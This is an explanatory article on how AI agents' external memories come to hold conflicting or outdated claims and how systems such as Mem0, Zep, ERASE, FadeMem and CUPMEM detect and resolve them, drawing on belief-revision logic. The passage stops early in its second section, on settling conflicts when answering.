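# Conflicting and outdated memories in AI agents: how they are detected and resolved, and what happens when an agent acts on them

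## How an agent's memory comes to hold incompatible claims

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to write text and choose actions, such as searching the web, running code, sending a message or filling in a booking form. The model retains nothing between sessions, because its weights, the numbers that determine its output, were fixed in training and the text of one session doesn't carry over to the next. Developers therefore give agents an external memory, a collection of notes that persists across sessions. A memory entry is one stored statement that the agent can retrieve later, and it may or may not include a date and a source.

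An agent's notes accumulate while the facts they describe change. After a few months, its memory may contain an old address beside a new one, a preference that applies only at work, or two figures from sources that disagree. A memory conflict exists when the agent cannot use all of two or more entries, as written, to make the same decision.

Suppose an office assistant stores on Monday that Thursday's planning meeting is in Room A, and on Wednesday that it is in Room B. On Thursday morning, someone asks the assistant to book a projector for the meeting.

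### One claim's path through memory

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, divide the working of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation picks out of a conversation or a tool's output whatever may be useful later. Evolution merges the new material into what the store already holds. Retrieval fetches the entries that bear on the task at hand, and then the agent acts. For a single agent they write the action at step $t$ as

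$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, \mathcal{Q})$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent currently observes, $m_t$ is the retrieved memory, $\mathcal{Q}$ is the task, and $\pi$ is the policy that turns these into an action. The full store does not appear in the formula. A conflict can affect the projector booking only through $m_t$, the handful of entries that retrieval happened to return.

Agents usually form memories by having a language model extract them. In the 2025 design of Mem0, an open-source memory system, a model read each new pair of messages, along with a running summary of the conversation and the ten preceding messages, and wrote short candidate facts (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, *Mem0*, 2025). From a chatty message about Thursday that included a reminder request and a joke, it would extract something like "planning meeting is in Room A". Extraction produces many facts. *Compaction, decay and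 reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) describes an extractor that produced 8,276 facts from ten long conversations, using an output format in which every record must name one entity and assert one thing about it.

The agent then stores the entry. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) lists text records, vector indexes, structural stores and hierarchical stores as options, and many systems combine them.

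Text files are the simplest form of memory. At the start of every session, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads plain text files containing instructions that people write, along with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes that it writes for itself. It loads this text without searching for the relevant lines, so conflicting entries, such as the two rooms, would both appear in the prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* warns that Claude "may pick one arbitrarily" when rules contradict each other, and advises people to review the files from time to time.

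A vector store keeps each entry with its embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from the text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A knowledge graph stores entities as nodes and relations as labelled links, so Monday's entry becomes a link labelled "takes place in" from "planning meeting" to "Room A". The conflict is easier to see in the graph, where two links with the same label run from the same node to different rooms, than in a vector store, which holds the two sentences without linking them.

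The last steps are reading and acting. A language model, called the reader, receives the request, the retrieved entries and perhaps some instructions, then uses the entries to answer or act. In this case, it fills in the form for one room or the other.

### Why similarity search brings back both rooms

Most memories retrieve by similarity. As *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes the method, the system encodes the query as a vector and returns the $k$ entries whose vectors lie nearest to it. The usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between query $q$ and entry $e$:

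$$\cos(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}$$

The request for a projector mentions the planning meeting but neither room. The two entries differ by a single letter, and nothing in the request would make either one score higher. Their scores will still differ slightly because of accidents of phrasing and of the embedding model. The calculation does not use time. If the store recorded a date with each entry, the date is in a separate field and does not affect the cosine similarity.

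*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) calls a question value-agnostic if it names the thing it asks about but gives no hint of the answer. For example, an agent's memory might have one entry that places the cyclist Peter Sagan at Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that places him at TotalEnergies. Both match the question of which team he rides for now. An entry is outdated, or stale, if it was true when the agent stored it but is no longer true. Murshed took facts from Wikidata that had changed between 2010 and 2020, stored every version in chronological order, and asked for the current value of each. Over 468 test facts, embedding search ranked an outdated version first on 53.0% of queries, and keyword search did slightly worse, at 59.2%. The facts had about two versions each, so 53% is roughly what picking a version at random would give.

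On 97.4% of the queries, the top five results from embedding search included both a current and an outdated version of the fact, which Murshed calls contamination. In the office example, the reader would therefore probably receive both Room A and Room B.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) makes the same argument about software, where a store may hold "the service runs on port 8000" and, after a migration, the same sentence with 8080. Yadav, who develops a commercial memory product, also compared pairs of sentences. A fact and a statement contradicting it had a mean cosine similarity of 0.812 (22 pairs), against 0.800 for a fact and a restatement of it (32 pairs). The samples are small, and the difference is only 0.012. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) cautions that people writing such test pairs tend to change one word to make a contradiction and many to make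 a paraphrase, so the scores may reflect shared wording more than an inability of embeddings to distinguish contradictions. This caution bears on claims about what embeddings can represent, but the problem remains for an agent's memory, because changes of room and port arrive in this near-identical wording.

### Where the second claim comes from

An agent's memory can come to hold incompatible claims because the world changed, such as when an organiser moved a meeting, or because the first claim was wrong from the start, such as when someone entered the wrong details. In both cases, the store ends up with the same two sentences.

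Sometimes the extractor creates a conflict that was not in the source. An organiser may write that a meeting is in Room A unless more than eight people sign up, in which case it is in Room B. If the extractor drops the condition, it stores two entries that contradict each other. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports lost conditions like this in tests of four memory systems. One source text said that a character named Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The retrieved entries mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When the question put his motivation at 5, the model replied that he probably would not begin a full build but might tinker, whereas the correct answer was no.

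Hedges, attributions and dates disappear in the same way. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) attributes this to developers tuning memory systems for short entries, speed and retrieval quality, all of which reward dropping words that do not carry the answer. It cites earlier work by Kwon, in which 55% of the entries that a memory system wrote from conversational hearsay lost the claim's epistemic status, compared with 7% of those written from business email. So "Sam thinks it might be Room B" can turn into "the meeting is in Room B". The entry has lost its provenance, the record of where it came from, when, and what it is based on, so a reader cannot tell a rumour from an announcement.

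An agent's sources can also contradict each other. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) lists users, assistants, tools, retrieved documents, stale trackers and third parties as possible sources of conflicting values. For example, the room calendar may give one value while a colleague gives another.

The risk grows when several agents write to one store. *LatticeMind* (2026) proposes a shared memory for this setting that handles contradictory claims. Commercial platforms already let agents share memory. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores of text documents that many sessions can attach, with read and write access by default. A developer can guard against collisions by allowing an update only if the document hasn't changed since the agent last read it. This stops one agent from silently overwriting another's edit,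 but it doesn't stop one agent from writing Room A in a file on meetings while another writes Room B in a file on logistics.

Finally, people's behaviour fluctuates. An organiser may move a meeting to Room B, back to Room A and then to Room B again, or someone may take up running, drop it and start over. Each memory entry was accurate when it was recorded.

Memories can also seem to conflict when they are about different people. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately mixes in facts about other people that resemble facts about the user. A colleague's planning meeting in Room B would be such a fact. It would rank high in a search for a projector's destination, even though it doesn't contradict anything.

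### A correction, a change, or two claims that both hold

These causes call for different treatment. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error, a change over time and a difference in context, and *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agents that also remember images and video, draws the same three-way distinction. The error may lie in either claim, which gives four cases for the meeting:

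| What happened | Status of "Room A" | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's message had a typo | Never true | Correct it, and recheck anything that rested on it |
| The organiser moved the meeting | True until the move | Keep it as history and mark it as no longer current |
| Wednesday's message was mistaken | Still true | Keep Room A and reject the newer claim |
| Room A is for meetings in person, Room B for video calls | True under its condition | Keep both entries and attach the conditions |

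Every row has the same pair of stored sentences. Superseding a claim means replacing it with a newer claim about the same fact, which is right when the meeting moved. But it deletes the only true entry if Wednesday's message was mistaken, and half of a correct answer if each room has its own use. Tao and colleagues build test cases around these differences. Their example of claims with conditions is a user who prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. Garg and colleagues describe the corresponding mistake in storage, where a system that already holds "Dan likes pizza" rejects "Dan likes burgers" as a contradiction.

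Dates don't always show which claim is current. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) uses a distinction from database research between when a value applies and when a system records it. If the agent rereads Monday's email on Thursday and stores its content again, Room A becomes the newest entry although nobody moved the meeting back. The agent has only observed an old claim again, so a store that treats every observation as a change will get the room wrong.

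### Explicit, implicit and propagated conflict

A conflict is explicit when a later message directly denies or corrects an earlier claim, as in "we are no longer in Room A". It is implicit when a later message makes an earlier claim false without mentioning it. For example, if an organiser writes that the caterers should deliver lunch for Thursday's meeting to Room B, the message implies that the meeting has moved there.

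*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines implicit conflict by two conditions. Let $m_o$ be an older message, $m_n$ a newer one, and $a$ an attribute of the user, such as home city. Let $v_o(a)$ be the belief about $a$ that the older message supports, and let $\mathcal{K}$ be general knowledge of the world.

*Belief incompatibility.* Given what everyone knows about the world, the newer message makes the older belief false:

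$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a)$$

*Non-explicit invalidation.* No message after the older one, up to and including the newer one, denies the belief, corrects it or marks it as out of date:

$$\forall m_j \in \{m_{o+1}, \dots, m_n\}: \neg\,\mathrm{ExplicitInv}(m_j, v_o(a))$$

Both must hold. Incompatibility without silence is an ordinary explicit correction, and silence without incompatibility is no conflict.

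Chao and colleagues then distinguish two types of conflict. In a same-attribute conflict, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user mentions early on that their home is in Seattle, then months later asks about getting the electricity connected at a flat they have just rented in Portland. Both messages are evidence about where the user lives. In a propagated conflict, a change in one fact makes a stored entry about a different, dependent fact false. For example, an agent has stored that a user cycles to work every day, and the user then reports a broken leg. The injury is a fact about health and the stored entry is about commuting, so linking them requires knowing that people generally can't cycle with a broken leg. Chao and colleagues write such a dependency as $b \xrightarrow{\mathcal{K}} a$, meaning that a change in attribute $b$ carries over to attribute $a$.

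Propagated conflicts make retrieval harder because a search may miss the newer entry. When one entry puts the planning meeting in Room A and another puts it in Room B, a search about the meeting returns both, and the difficulty is choosing between them. But if the newer entry reads "Facilities has closed Room A for rewiring until Monday", it does not mention the meeting, so the same search may return only "planning meeting is in Room A". Chao and colleagues point to the same danger for the cyclist, because a question about commuting resembles the cycling entry far more than the injury entry.

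The logical symbol in the definition sets a stricter standard than the examples meet. A person can have the electricity connected at a second home in Portland while still living in Seattle. A broken leg prevents cycling for some months, and Chao and colleagues themselves say that it affects only the entry's near-term applicability. Detecting an implicit conflict therefore often means judging what is likely, and the right response may be to set an entry aside for a while. This is hard for models, and the best one that Chao and colleagues evaluated answered 55.2% of their queries correctly.

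### Conflicts that the record cannot settle

In all the cases so far, a well-informed observer could say which room is right. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 cases where the stored evidence does not determine an answer, even though every record may be true. In each case, the answer depends on a variable that neither the memory nor the request supplies.

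For 193 of them, the variable is context. Entry $m_i$ holds if and only if the context $c$ lies in a region $C_i$. The regions do not overlap, and the request does not specify $c$. If the user had asked for a projector "for Thursday's video call", the entries about in-person meetings and video calls would have determined the room, but a request for "the meeting" does not indicate which entry applies. The same pair of entries can therefore be easy or impossible to reconcile, depending on the request.

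Another 121 concern fluctuating behaviour. The entries report values that change over time and never settle, because the person keeps adopting a habit, struggling with it, abandoning it and trying again. The latest value shows which stage the person was in at the last report, but their current stage is unknown.

The remaining 227 are contradictions between two or more sources whose relative reliability is uncertain. If the agent knew that the room calendar always overrides what colleagues say, it could simply follow the calendar. Extraction makes such cases worse. Yang and colleagues found that memory systems often keep the topical facts but lose the links to context, time and source that would let a reader recognise the conflict.

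### Memory entries and trained-in knowledge

An older line of research studies clashes between what a model learned in training and what its prompt contains. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the common taxonomy. A context-memory conflict is a contradiction between text in the prompt and what the model learned in training. An intra-memory conflict occurs when the model answers the same question differently depending on its wording. An inter-context conflict is a contradiction between pieces of text in the same prompt. These terms can be confusing because "memory" in them means the model's weights.

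The clash between Room A and Room B is an inter-context conflict, because the model learned nothing about Thursday's meeting in training and both claims reach it as retrieved text. This gives the agent's designer more ways to resolve the conflict. A stored entry can carry a date and a source, which a fact in the model's weights lacks, and the agent can edit or delete the entry.

Designers disagree about what the agent should do when its stored claims name two rooms and there is only one projector. Write-time resolution chooses between the claims when the new one arrives, so the agent already treats one room as current when the request comes in. Read-time resolution stores every claim and chooses between them only when a question requires it. A more cautious approach is to keep the conflict open, recording the source and conditions of each claim, until further evidence or a reply from the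 user settles it. Other designers would have the agent treat any stored claim as a lead and check the room calendar before booking.

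## First view: settle the conflict when a claim is stored

An assistant that uses write-time resolution settles the conflict between the two rooms on Wednesday, when the second message arrives. It searches its store for earlier claims about where the planning meeting is, finds Room A, and either replaces that entry or marks it as no longer current.

An agent has more information for settling a conflict when it stores a claim than when it later uses it. On Wednesday it has the whole message, its sender, its date and the conversation around it. On Thursday, when someone asks for the projector, it has only a short sentence, and extraction may have dropped a hedge or a condition. An agent that waits also has to settle the conflict again at every request, and it may not decide the same way each time. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds that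 even if future models reason well about inconsistent facts, resolving conflicts at storage lets all later queries share the computation.

Propagated conflicts, in which a new fact undermines other stored claims, strengthen the case for settling conflicts at storage. When a user reports a broken leg, the agent can immediately check which other memories the injury affects, whereas a later search about commuting may not retrieve the injury. And if the store keeps only one current value per fact, a search cannot return an outdated version along with the current one, as similarity search often does.

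### The logic of changing a belief

Philosophers and logicians worked out what such a decision should look like well before language models existed. The standard theory goes back to a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is called AGM after their initials. It represents what an agent believes as a belief set $K$, a set of sentences that includes all its own logical consequences. This is an idealization, since nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs. On Isaac Levi's reading, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, $K$ contains what the agent is committed to believing.

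AGM has three operations:

- Expansion, $K + p$, adds the sentence $p$ and whatever follows from it, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, $K \div p$, gives up $p$, along with enough other sentences that the remainder no longer implies $p$. It adds nothing.
- Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever stands in its way.

The Levi identity defines the third operation by means of the other two. To accept $p$, first stop believing its negation, then add it:

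$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The theory also sets requirements that any acceptable revision must meet. The new sentence must end up among the beliefs, $p \in K * p$ (success), and the result must contain no contradiction unless $p$ is itself contradictory (consistency). Several of the other requirements are based on the idea of minimal change, that an agent should give up no more than it must. So if $p$ contradicts nothing in $K$, revision is plain addition, $K * p = K + p$. A memory system that deletes "Dan likes pizza" when it stores "Dan likes burgers" breaks this rule.

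Here is the meeting worked through. Let $a$ stand for "the meeting is in Room A", $b$ for "the meeting is in Room B" and $f$ for "the projector goes to the first floor". On Monday the assistant has three sentences:

$$a, \qquad \neg(a \wedge b), \qquad a \rightarrow f$$

The middle one says that the meeting isn't in both rooms. Together they imply $\neg b$ and $f$. On Wednesday $b$ arrives, so the assistant must first contract by $\neg b$. Since $a$ and $\neg(a \wedge b)$ jointly imply $\neg b$, one of them has to go, and there are two ways to remove just enough:

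$$\{a,\; a \rightarrow f\} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \{\neg(a \wedge b),\; a \rightarrow f\}$$

Logic alone doesn't determine which of the two sets to keep. An assistant that kept the first would conclude that the meeting is in both rooms at once. AGM therefore needs a way to choose, such as ranking beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up, called epistemic entrenchment. The rule that a meeting has one room is more entrenched than Monday's message, so the assistant keeps the second set and adds $b$. It now believes $\neg a$, and $f$ no longer follows from its beliefs.

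That last step worked because the contraction ran on a short list of stored sentences, much like an agent's memory. In a full belief set, $f$ is itself a member, and a contraction can satisfy every AGM requirement without removing it, so the projector still goes to the first floor. Removing such leftover beliefs requires some record of what each belief is based on.

AGM also takes a lot of computation. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) notes that its revision operations are in general co-NP-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, and that the theory offers little guidance on where an agent should get its entrenchment ordering. The memory systems described below avoid both problems by asking a language model to judge a few similar entries. An example the paper adapts from a textbook suggests what this shortcut can miss. John was born in Portugal,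 Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots. The agent then learns that Massaguassú isn't a country, and that it is in Brazil. These five statements can't all be true, but no two of them contradict each other, so a program that compares the new claim with one stored claim at a time would accept them all.

### Correcting a mistake versus recording a change

AGM suits an agent that learns more about a static world. Databases mostly have to record changes in the world, and Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave that problem a separate theory in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). They call the first task revision and the second update. Their example of an update is an instruction to raise Joe's salary by 5%. They argue that the AGM postulates need drastic modification before they can describe updates.

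To see why, suppose instead that the assistant in the office example knows that exactly one of the two rooms has a projector, but not which one. It then stores "Room A has a projector".

If a colleague looked into Room A and saw a projector there, the assistant should conclude that Room B has none. This is revision, and here it simply adds the new sentence, which contradicts nothing. But if a technician has just installed a new projector in Room A, that conclusion does not follow. Either Room A already had the original projector and Room B still has none, or Room B had it and now both rooms have one. The assistant should therefore conclude that Room A has a projector and leave open whether Room B does.

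The formal difference lies in what the agent compares. In revision it looks for the situations satisfying the new sentence $\mu$ that are closest to its beliefs $\psi$ taken as a whole. In update it takes each situation $w$ that it considers possible, changes that one as little as $\mu$ requires, and collects the results:

$$\psi \diamond \mu = \bigcup_{w \models \psi} \min(\mu, \leq_w)$$

where $\leq_w$ ranks situations by their closeness to $w$. Update has critics of its own. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change* (1994) shows that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

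In these terms, correcting a typo in Monday's message is revision and recording that the meeting has moved is update, although the store contains the same two sentences in either case. The message that gives the new room is the best evidence of which one happened, which is another reason to decide while the agent is still reading that message.

### Mem0: add, update, delete or leave

Mem0's 2025 design is about the simplest version of the idea. For each candidate fact, Mem0 fetches the ten stored entries with the most similar embeddings and gives them and the candidate to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model picks one of four operations. ADD creates an entry when nothing equivalent exists, UPDATE adds complementary detail to an existing entry, DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing. Chhikara and colleagues trained no separate classifier and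 rely on the language model to choose the operation. When "planning meeting is in Room B" comes in, the ten retrieved entries should include the one that gives Room A, and the model should delete it.

Another version of Mem0 stores a graph. When new information arrives, a language model looks for relations in the graph that the information makes obsolete. It marks them as invalid rather than removing them, so that the agent can still reason about earlier periods.

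Chhikara and colleagues measured 91% lower latency at the 95th percentile and over 90% fewer tokens than when the model reads the entire conversation history. Most of that reduction must come from storing short facts, and a memory that never deleted anything would get much of the same benefit. The figures are therefore better evidence for compact memories than for settling conflicts early.

### Zep: when a fact held, and when the system knew

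*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial memory service that runs on a knowledge graph engine called Graphiti. Graphiti keeps every incoming message in full as an "episode". A language model extracts entities and facts from each episode, using the last four messages as context, and each fact becomes an edge between two entities. The model then compares the new edge with related edges already in the graph. If it finds a contradiction between two facts whose periods of validity overlap, Graphiti marks the older fact as ending when the newer one begins.

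Each edge carries four timestamps. Two record when the fact started and stopped being true in the world, and two record when the system created the edge and when it marked the edge as invalid. An example on Graphiti's documentation page *Temporal model* shows why both pairs are useful. On 1 March 2025, the system reads a January 2023 article that names Alice as the chief executive of Acme. Two weeks later, it reads that Bob took over on 1 January 2024.

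| | Alice is CEO | Bob is CEO |
|---|---|---|
| Became true | 1 January 2023 | 1 January 2024 |
| Stopped being true | 1 January 2024 | no date |
| System created the edge | 1 March 2025 | 15 March 2025 |
| System marked it invalid | 15 March 2025 | no date |

Suppose the agent emailed Alice as chief executive on 10 March 2025. Bob had held the post for over a year by then, but the agent's records still named Alice. The first two rows show that the email was wrong, and the last two show that the agent had no way of knowing. Neither fact could be recovered from a store that kept only the current value.

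When Graphiti decides which edge to invalidate, it "consistently prioritizes new information" (Rasmussen et al.), where new means recently recorded. This rule treats every contradiction as an update in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense, meaning a change in the world. If Room A was a typo and the extractor dates the correction from Wednesday, the graph will show that the meeting was in Room A from Monday to Wednesday, which was never true. A system with two timelines can represent a correction properly by closing its record of the old claim and asserting no period when that claim was true, but somebody has to tell the system that the new claim is a correction.

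Zep doesn't hide old facts completely, either. According to Zep's documentation, the text passed to the model includes the dates on which each fact became valid and stopped being valid. If that text includes an invalidated fact, the model has to use the end date to identify the fact as outdated.

### ERASE: editing the neighbours

Mem0 and Zep look for stored claims that a new claim contradicts. ERASE, the method that Li and colleagues propose, also tries to correct those claims. When a document arrives, ERASE retrieves the stored facts most similar to it and asks a language model to classify each as reinforced, unaffected or made false. In a second pass, it asks the model to rewrite each false fact into a true one, given the document and the facts that the first pass did not classify as false. Finally, it extracts new facts from the document.

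The rewriting pass lets ERASE correct sentences that are only partly wrong. If the store says that Mary and Bob work at UPS and ERASE then reads that UPS fired Mary, it can rewrite the entry as "Bob works at UPS". The model can also use facts that are still true to replace the outdated part. For example, if the store contains "Mary is coworkers with Bob" and "Quinn works at Amazon", and Mary moves to Amazon, the model can change the first entry to "Mary is coworkers with Quinn".

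Li and colleagues tested ERASE on a stream of 1,149 news articles and on 100 synthetic conversations in which people's jobs, friends and hobbies change. By the end of the news stream, Mixtral-8x7B scored 13 points higher with ERASE than with ordinary retrieval of passages, and the smaller Llama-3-8B about 6 points higher. The conversations allow a more telling comparison, because one baseline stored extracted facts but never edited them. These are the scores on facts that had changed at least twice, in conversations that stated every change directly:

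| | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve passages | 50.9% | 55.2% |
| Retrieve extracted facts, no editing | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| ERASE | 57.9% | 65.2% |
| Read the whole conversation | 75.7% | not tested |

Editing alone adds three to five points here, a modest gain that falls well short of what Mixtral achieved when given the full text. When the agent had to infer a change, ERASE did no better than leaving the facts unedited.

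Whether ERASE saves tokens depends on how the agent is used. Reading a full conversation took 7,300 tokens per question. ERASE took about 1,700, plus a fixed 42,000 for each chunk of conversation it processed, so it uses fewer tokens overall only after roughly eight questions per chunk. Ordinary retrieval doesn't have this fixed overhead. Li and colleagues defend the extra processing by assuming that queries far outnumber insertions, as on the web, where they compare 252,000 new sites a day with 8.5 billion Google searches. A personal assistant may well be in the opposite position, since people mention many things that nobody asks about again.

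### FadeMem: weakening the older claim

Deleting and invalidating are both all-or-nothing. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, give every memory a strength between 0 and 1 that decays over time, and treat a contradiction as a reason to lower it. A language model compares a new memory with each similar old one and labels the pair compatible or contradictory, or says that one subsumes the other. Compatible memories coexist, and the more general of two overlapping memories absorbs the more specific. For a contradiction, FadeMem multiplies the strength $v_i$ of the older memory by a suppression factor:

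$$v_i \leftarrow v_i \cdot \exp\!\left(-\rho \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{new}} - \tau_i}{W_{\text{age}}},\, 0,\, 1\right)\right)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{new}}$ and $\tau_i$ are the times when the agent stored the two memories, $W_{\text{age}}$ is a window in days, $\rho$ sets the maximum suppression, and the clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. FadeMem prunes a memory once its strength falls below a threshold.

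Suppression grows with the gap in age, so it is weakest when a correction follows quickly, a consequence the FadeMem paper doesn't discuss. If $\rho = 1$ and the window is 30 days, for example, a claim at least a month older than its replacement keeps 37% of its strength, but Room A, two days older than Room B, keeps 94%. A typo corrected within a minute keeps almost all of its strength. FadeMem also strengthens a memory each time the agent accesses it. A similarity search for the meeting is likely to return both Room A and Room B, and that access would raise Room A's strength again.

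Wei and colleagues injected 4,075 conflicts into simulated 30-day interactions and checked how often each system chose the right way to handle them. FadeMem chose correctly for 66.2% of contradictions and 87.1% of plain updates. Mem0 chose correctly for 62.3% of contradictions and 84.7% of plain updates.

### CUPMEM: a verdict on each old belief

Chao and colleagues, who defined implicit conflict, also built CUPMEM, a prototype meant to resolve it. CUPMEM sorts information about a user into ten domains, such as health or transport, each with several slots. Some slots hold one value, like the user's home location, and others hold several, like lasting preferences. A second home city therefore probably replaces the first, but a second favourite food doesn't.

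When a session ends up in memory, CUPMEM extracts candidate updates and first settles matters within the slots they belong to. It then looks further afield. A language model predicts which other parts of the schema the change might affect, so that a new entry under health can prompt a check of the slot for how the user commutes. A limited search of the rest of the store serves as a fallback. For each old belief that turns up, another call to the model returns one of four verdicts:

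- KEEP leaves the belief active.
- STALE archives it as history.
- REPLACE puts a new value in its place.
- UNKNOWN records that the old value is no longer safe to use, although nobody yet knows the new one.

The last verdict has no counterpart in Mem0's list. If a user who cycles to work breaks a leg and hasn't said how they get there now, CUPMEM can block the old answer without making up a new one.

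The system then checks whether the store supports a request's premise, contradicts it or leaves it open. The reader may base its answer on active beliefs but may use archived ones only as background. If a user asks for a bicycle maintenance plan "since I ride every day", the system blocks that premise because the cycling entry is archived.

GPT-4o-mini alone correctly answered 8.7% of Chao and colleagues' queries about implicit conflicts, while CUPMEM, using the same model, correctly answered 68.0%. Five other memory systems using this model scored between 5.1% and 17.8%, so the presence of a memory system does not by itself explain CUPMEM's higher score.

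CUPMEM's accuracy varied widely by kind of question. Asked directly whether an old belief still held, it was right about 90% of the time. When a question assumed the old belief was still true, it resisted the assumption in 78% of same-attribute conflicts and 75% of propagated ones. But when the user wanted ordinary advice, such as a commute plan for the week, it took the change into account in only 32% of same-attribute conflicts and 43% of propagated ones. The grader was somewhat strict on these advice questions. In a check on other models' answers, it rejected 7 of the 42 that people accepted. Correcting for that would raise the two scores to perhaps 38% and 52%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model with no memory system, scored 71% and 55% by reading the conversation log.

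One plausible explanation is that the first two kinds of question mention the old belief, which leads the system straight to the archived entry. A request for a commute plan mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg, so the system has to look for the entry without being prompted. If it doesn't, settling the conflict when the claim was stored doesn't help.

Another reason for caution about the 68% is that all 400 test scenarios contain a belief that has become outdated. A system that retired old beliefs too readily would not lose points on such a test, so the score gives little indication of how often CUPMEM archives beliefs that are still true.

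### Overwriting or marking as invalid

These designs differ most in what remains of the losing claim.

| System | What happens to the older claim | What remains of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, text version | Deleted | Nothing in the store of facts |
| Mem0, graph version | Marked invalid | The relation |
| Zep | Given an end date | The fact, its dates and the original message |
| ERASE | Marked false, or rewritten | A dated history if marked, none if rewritten |
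| FadeMem | Weakened | The entry, until pruning |
| CUPMEM | Archived as stale | The entry, its date and its evidence |

Deletion keeps the store small and prevents the old value from resurfacing, but it relies entirely on one judgement by one language model. Marking a claim as invalid takes up storage and requires a filter to keep old values out of answers, but it allows mistakes to be corrected. *Graph-based Agent Memory* argues for invalidation because it preserves a faithful history of how things changed.

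Designers seem to be moving this way. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists several newer systems that supersede claims, including MemStrata, which applies fixed rules to a ledger with both timelines, and TOKI, which keeps overridden facts in audit records. Keeping the old entry isn't quite enough, though. A talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, points out that when a graph merges two entities, the merged entity must inherit the source links of both, or the merge silently removes evidence. Invalidation should likewise record the message that caused it.

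### Objections and replies

Critics of write-time resolution worry most that it will delete true claims by mistake. Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, collects cases in which this happens easily. In some, a sentence carries two facts and only one has changed, so replacing the sentence loses the other. In others, two identifiers share a long beginning, such as alice@x and alice.smith@x, and an instruction to forget one deletes both. One remedy is to edit more finely, as ERASE does with Mary and Bob. Another is to tell the system which slots may hold several values, as CUPMEM does. It also matters when the language model acts during the write. Yang, who develops one of the memory stores in the comparison, found that a model that only processed facts on their way in got none of these cases right, whereas one that planned the change itself got 78–85% right.

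The other half of the reply, that old claims are marked instead of deleted, is only partly convincing. An archived claim can in principle be recovered, but somebody must first suspect that it was true, and the design is meant to stop the reader from relying on it. If the assistant wrongly archives Room A on Wednesday, it will have no sign on Thursday that the room was ever in dispute. An assistant that retrieved both rooms could at least have asked which was correct.

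A related objection is that people often want the history. Someone may ask which room a meeting was originally in, perhaps because the caterers got the first version of the invitation. A store that holds only current values doesn't contain the answer. This objection is decisive against plain overwriting but has little force against Zep or CUPMEM, which keep old claims on purpose. ERASE keeps a dated record of when each fact was true or false, but it starts a new record when it rewrites an entry, so the entry's previous content is lost.

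The most serious objection is that these methods favor the newer claim even when it is wrong. AGM's success requirement guarantees that the incoming sentence ends up among the beliefs, however dubious it is. Graphiti's rule for contradictions also favors the newer claim, FadeMem always weakens the older memory, and CUPMEM lets only later evidence revise earlier entries. If Wednesday's message was the mistaken one, these three systems will tend to discard the correct room. Logicians recognized this problem in AGM and developed versions of revision without the success requirement. In these versions, an agent may hold core beliefs that it refuses to give up. It rejects any input that contradicts them, or accepts only the part it can reconcile with them.

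A memory system can do something similar. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, give the example of a clinical store that receives a target blood pressure of below 160/100 when the guidelines specify below 130/80. Their system, MOSAIC, compares each new claim with its nearest neighbours in the graph before saving it. If they conflict, MOSAIC can update the old entry, reject the new one, or flag both for a person to review, depending on which has stronger evidence. In their test, it detected 66% of 50 errors planted in hypertension guidelines.

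Write-time resolution doesn't have to let the newest claim win, but the alternatives have biases too. For example, MOSAIC's confidence score rises when a new value agrees with what is already stored. This is a sensible protection against errors, but it also counts against every real change, such as a rescheduled meeting, because the new value disagrees with the old entry.

The question of authority gets harder once several people or agents can write to the same memory. If the store settles each conflict when a claim arrives, anyone allowed to write can also overrule what someone else wrote earlier. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker inserts a false fact into ERASE, the system propagates its consequences too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, finds that few projects on graph memories specify who may rewrite a relation.

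## Second view: keep every claim and settle the conflict when answering

On Wednesday, an assistant that uses read-time resolution adds "planning meeting is in Room B" to its memory and leaves the older entry unchanged. On Thursday, when someone asks for a projector, it retrieves both entries, compares their dates and books the projector for Room B.

The main advantage is that the store never loses a true claim. If an add-only assistant picks the wrong room on Thursday, both entries are still there when someone reports the mistake.

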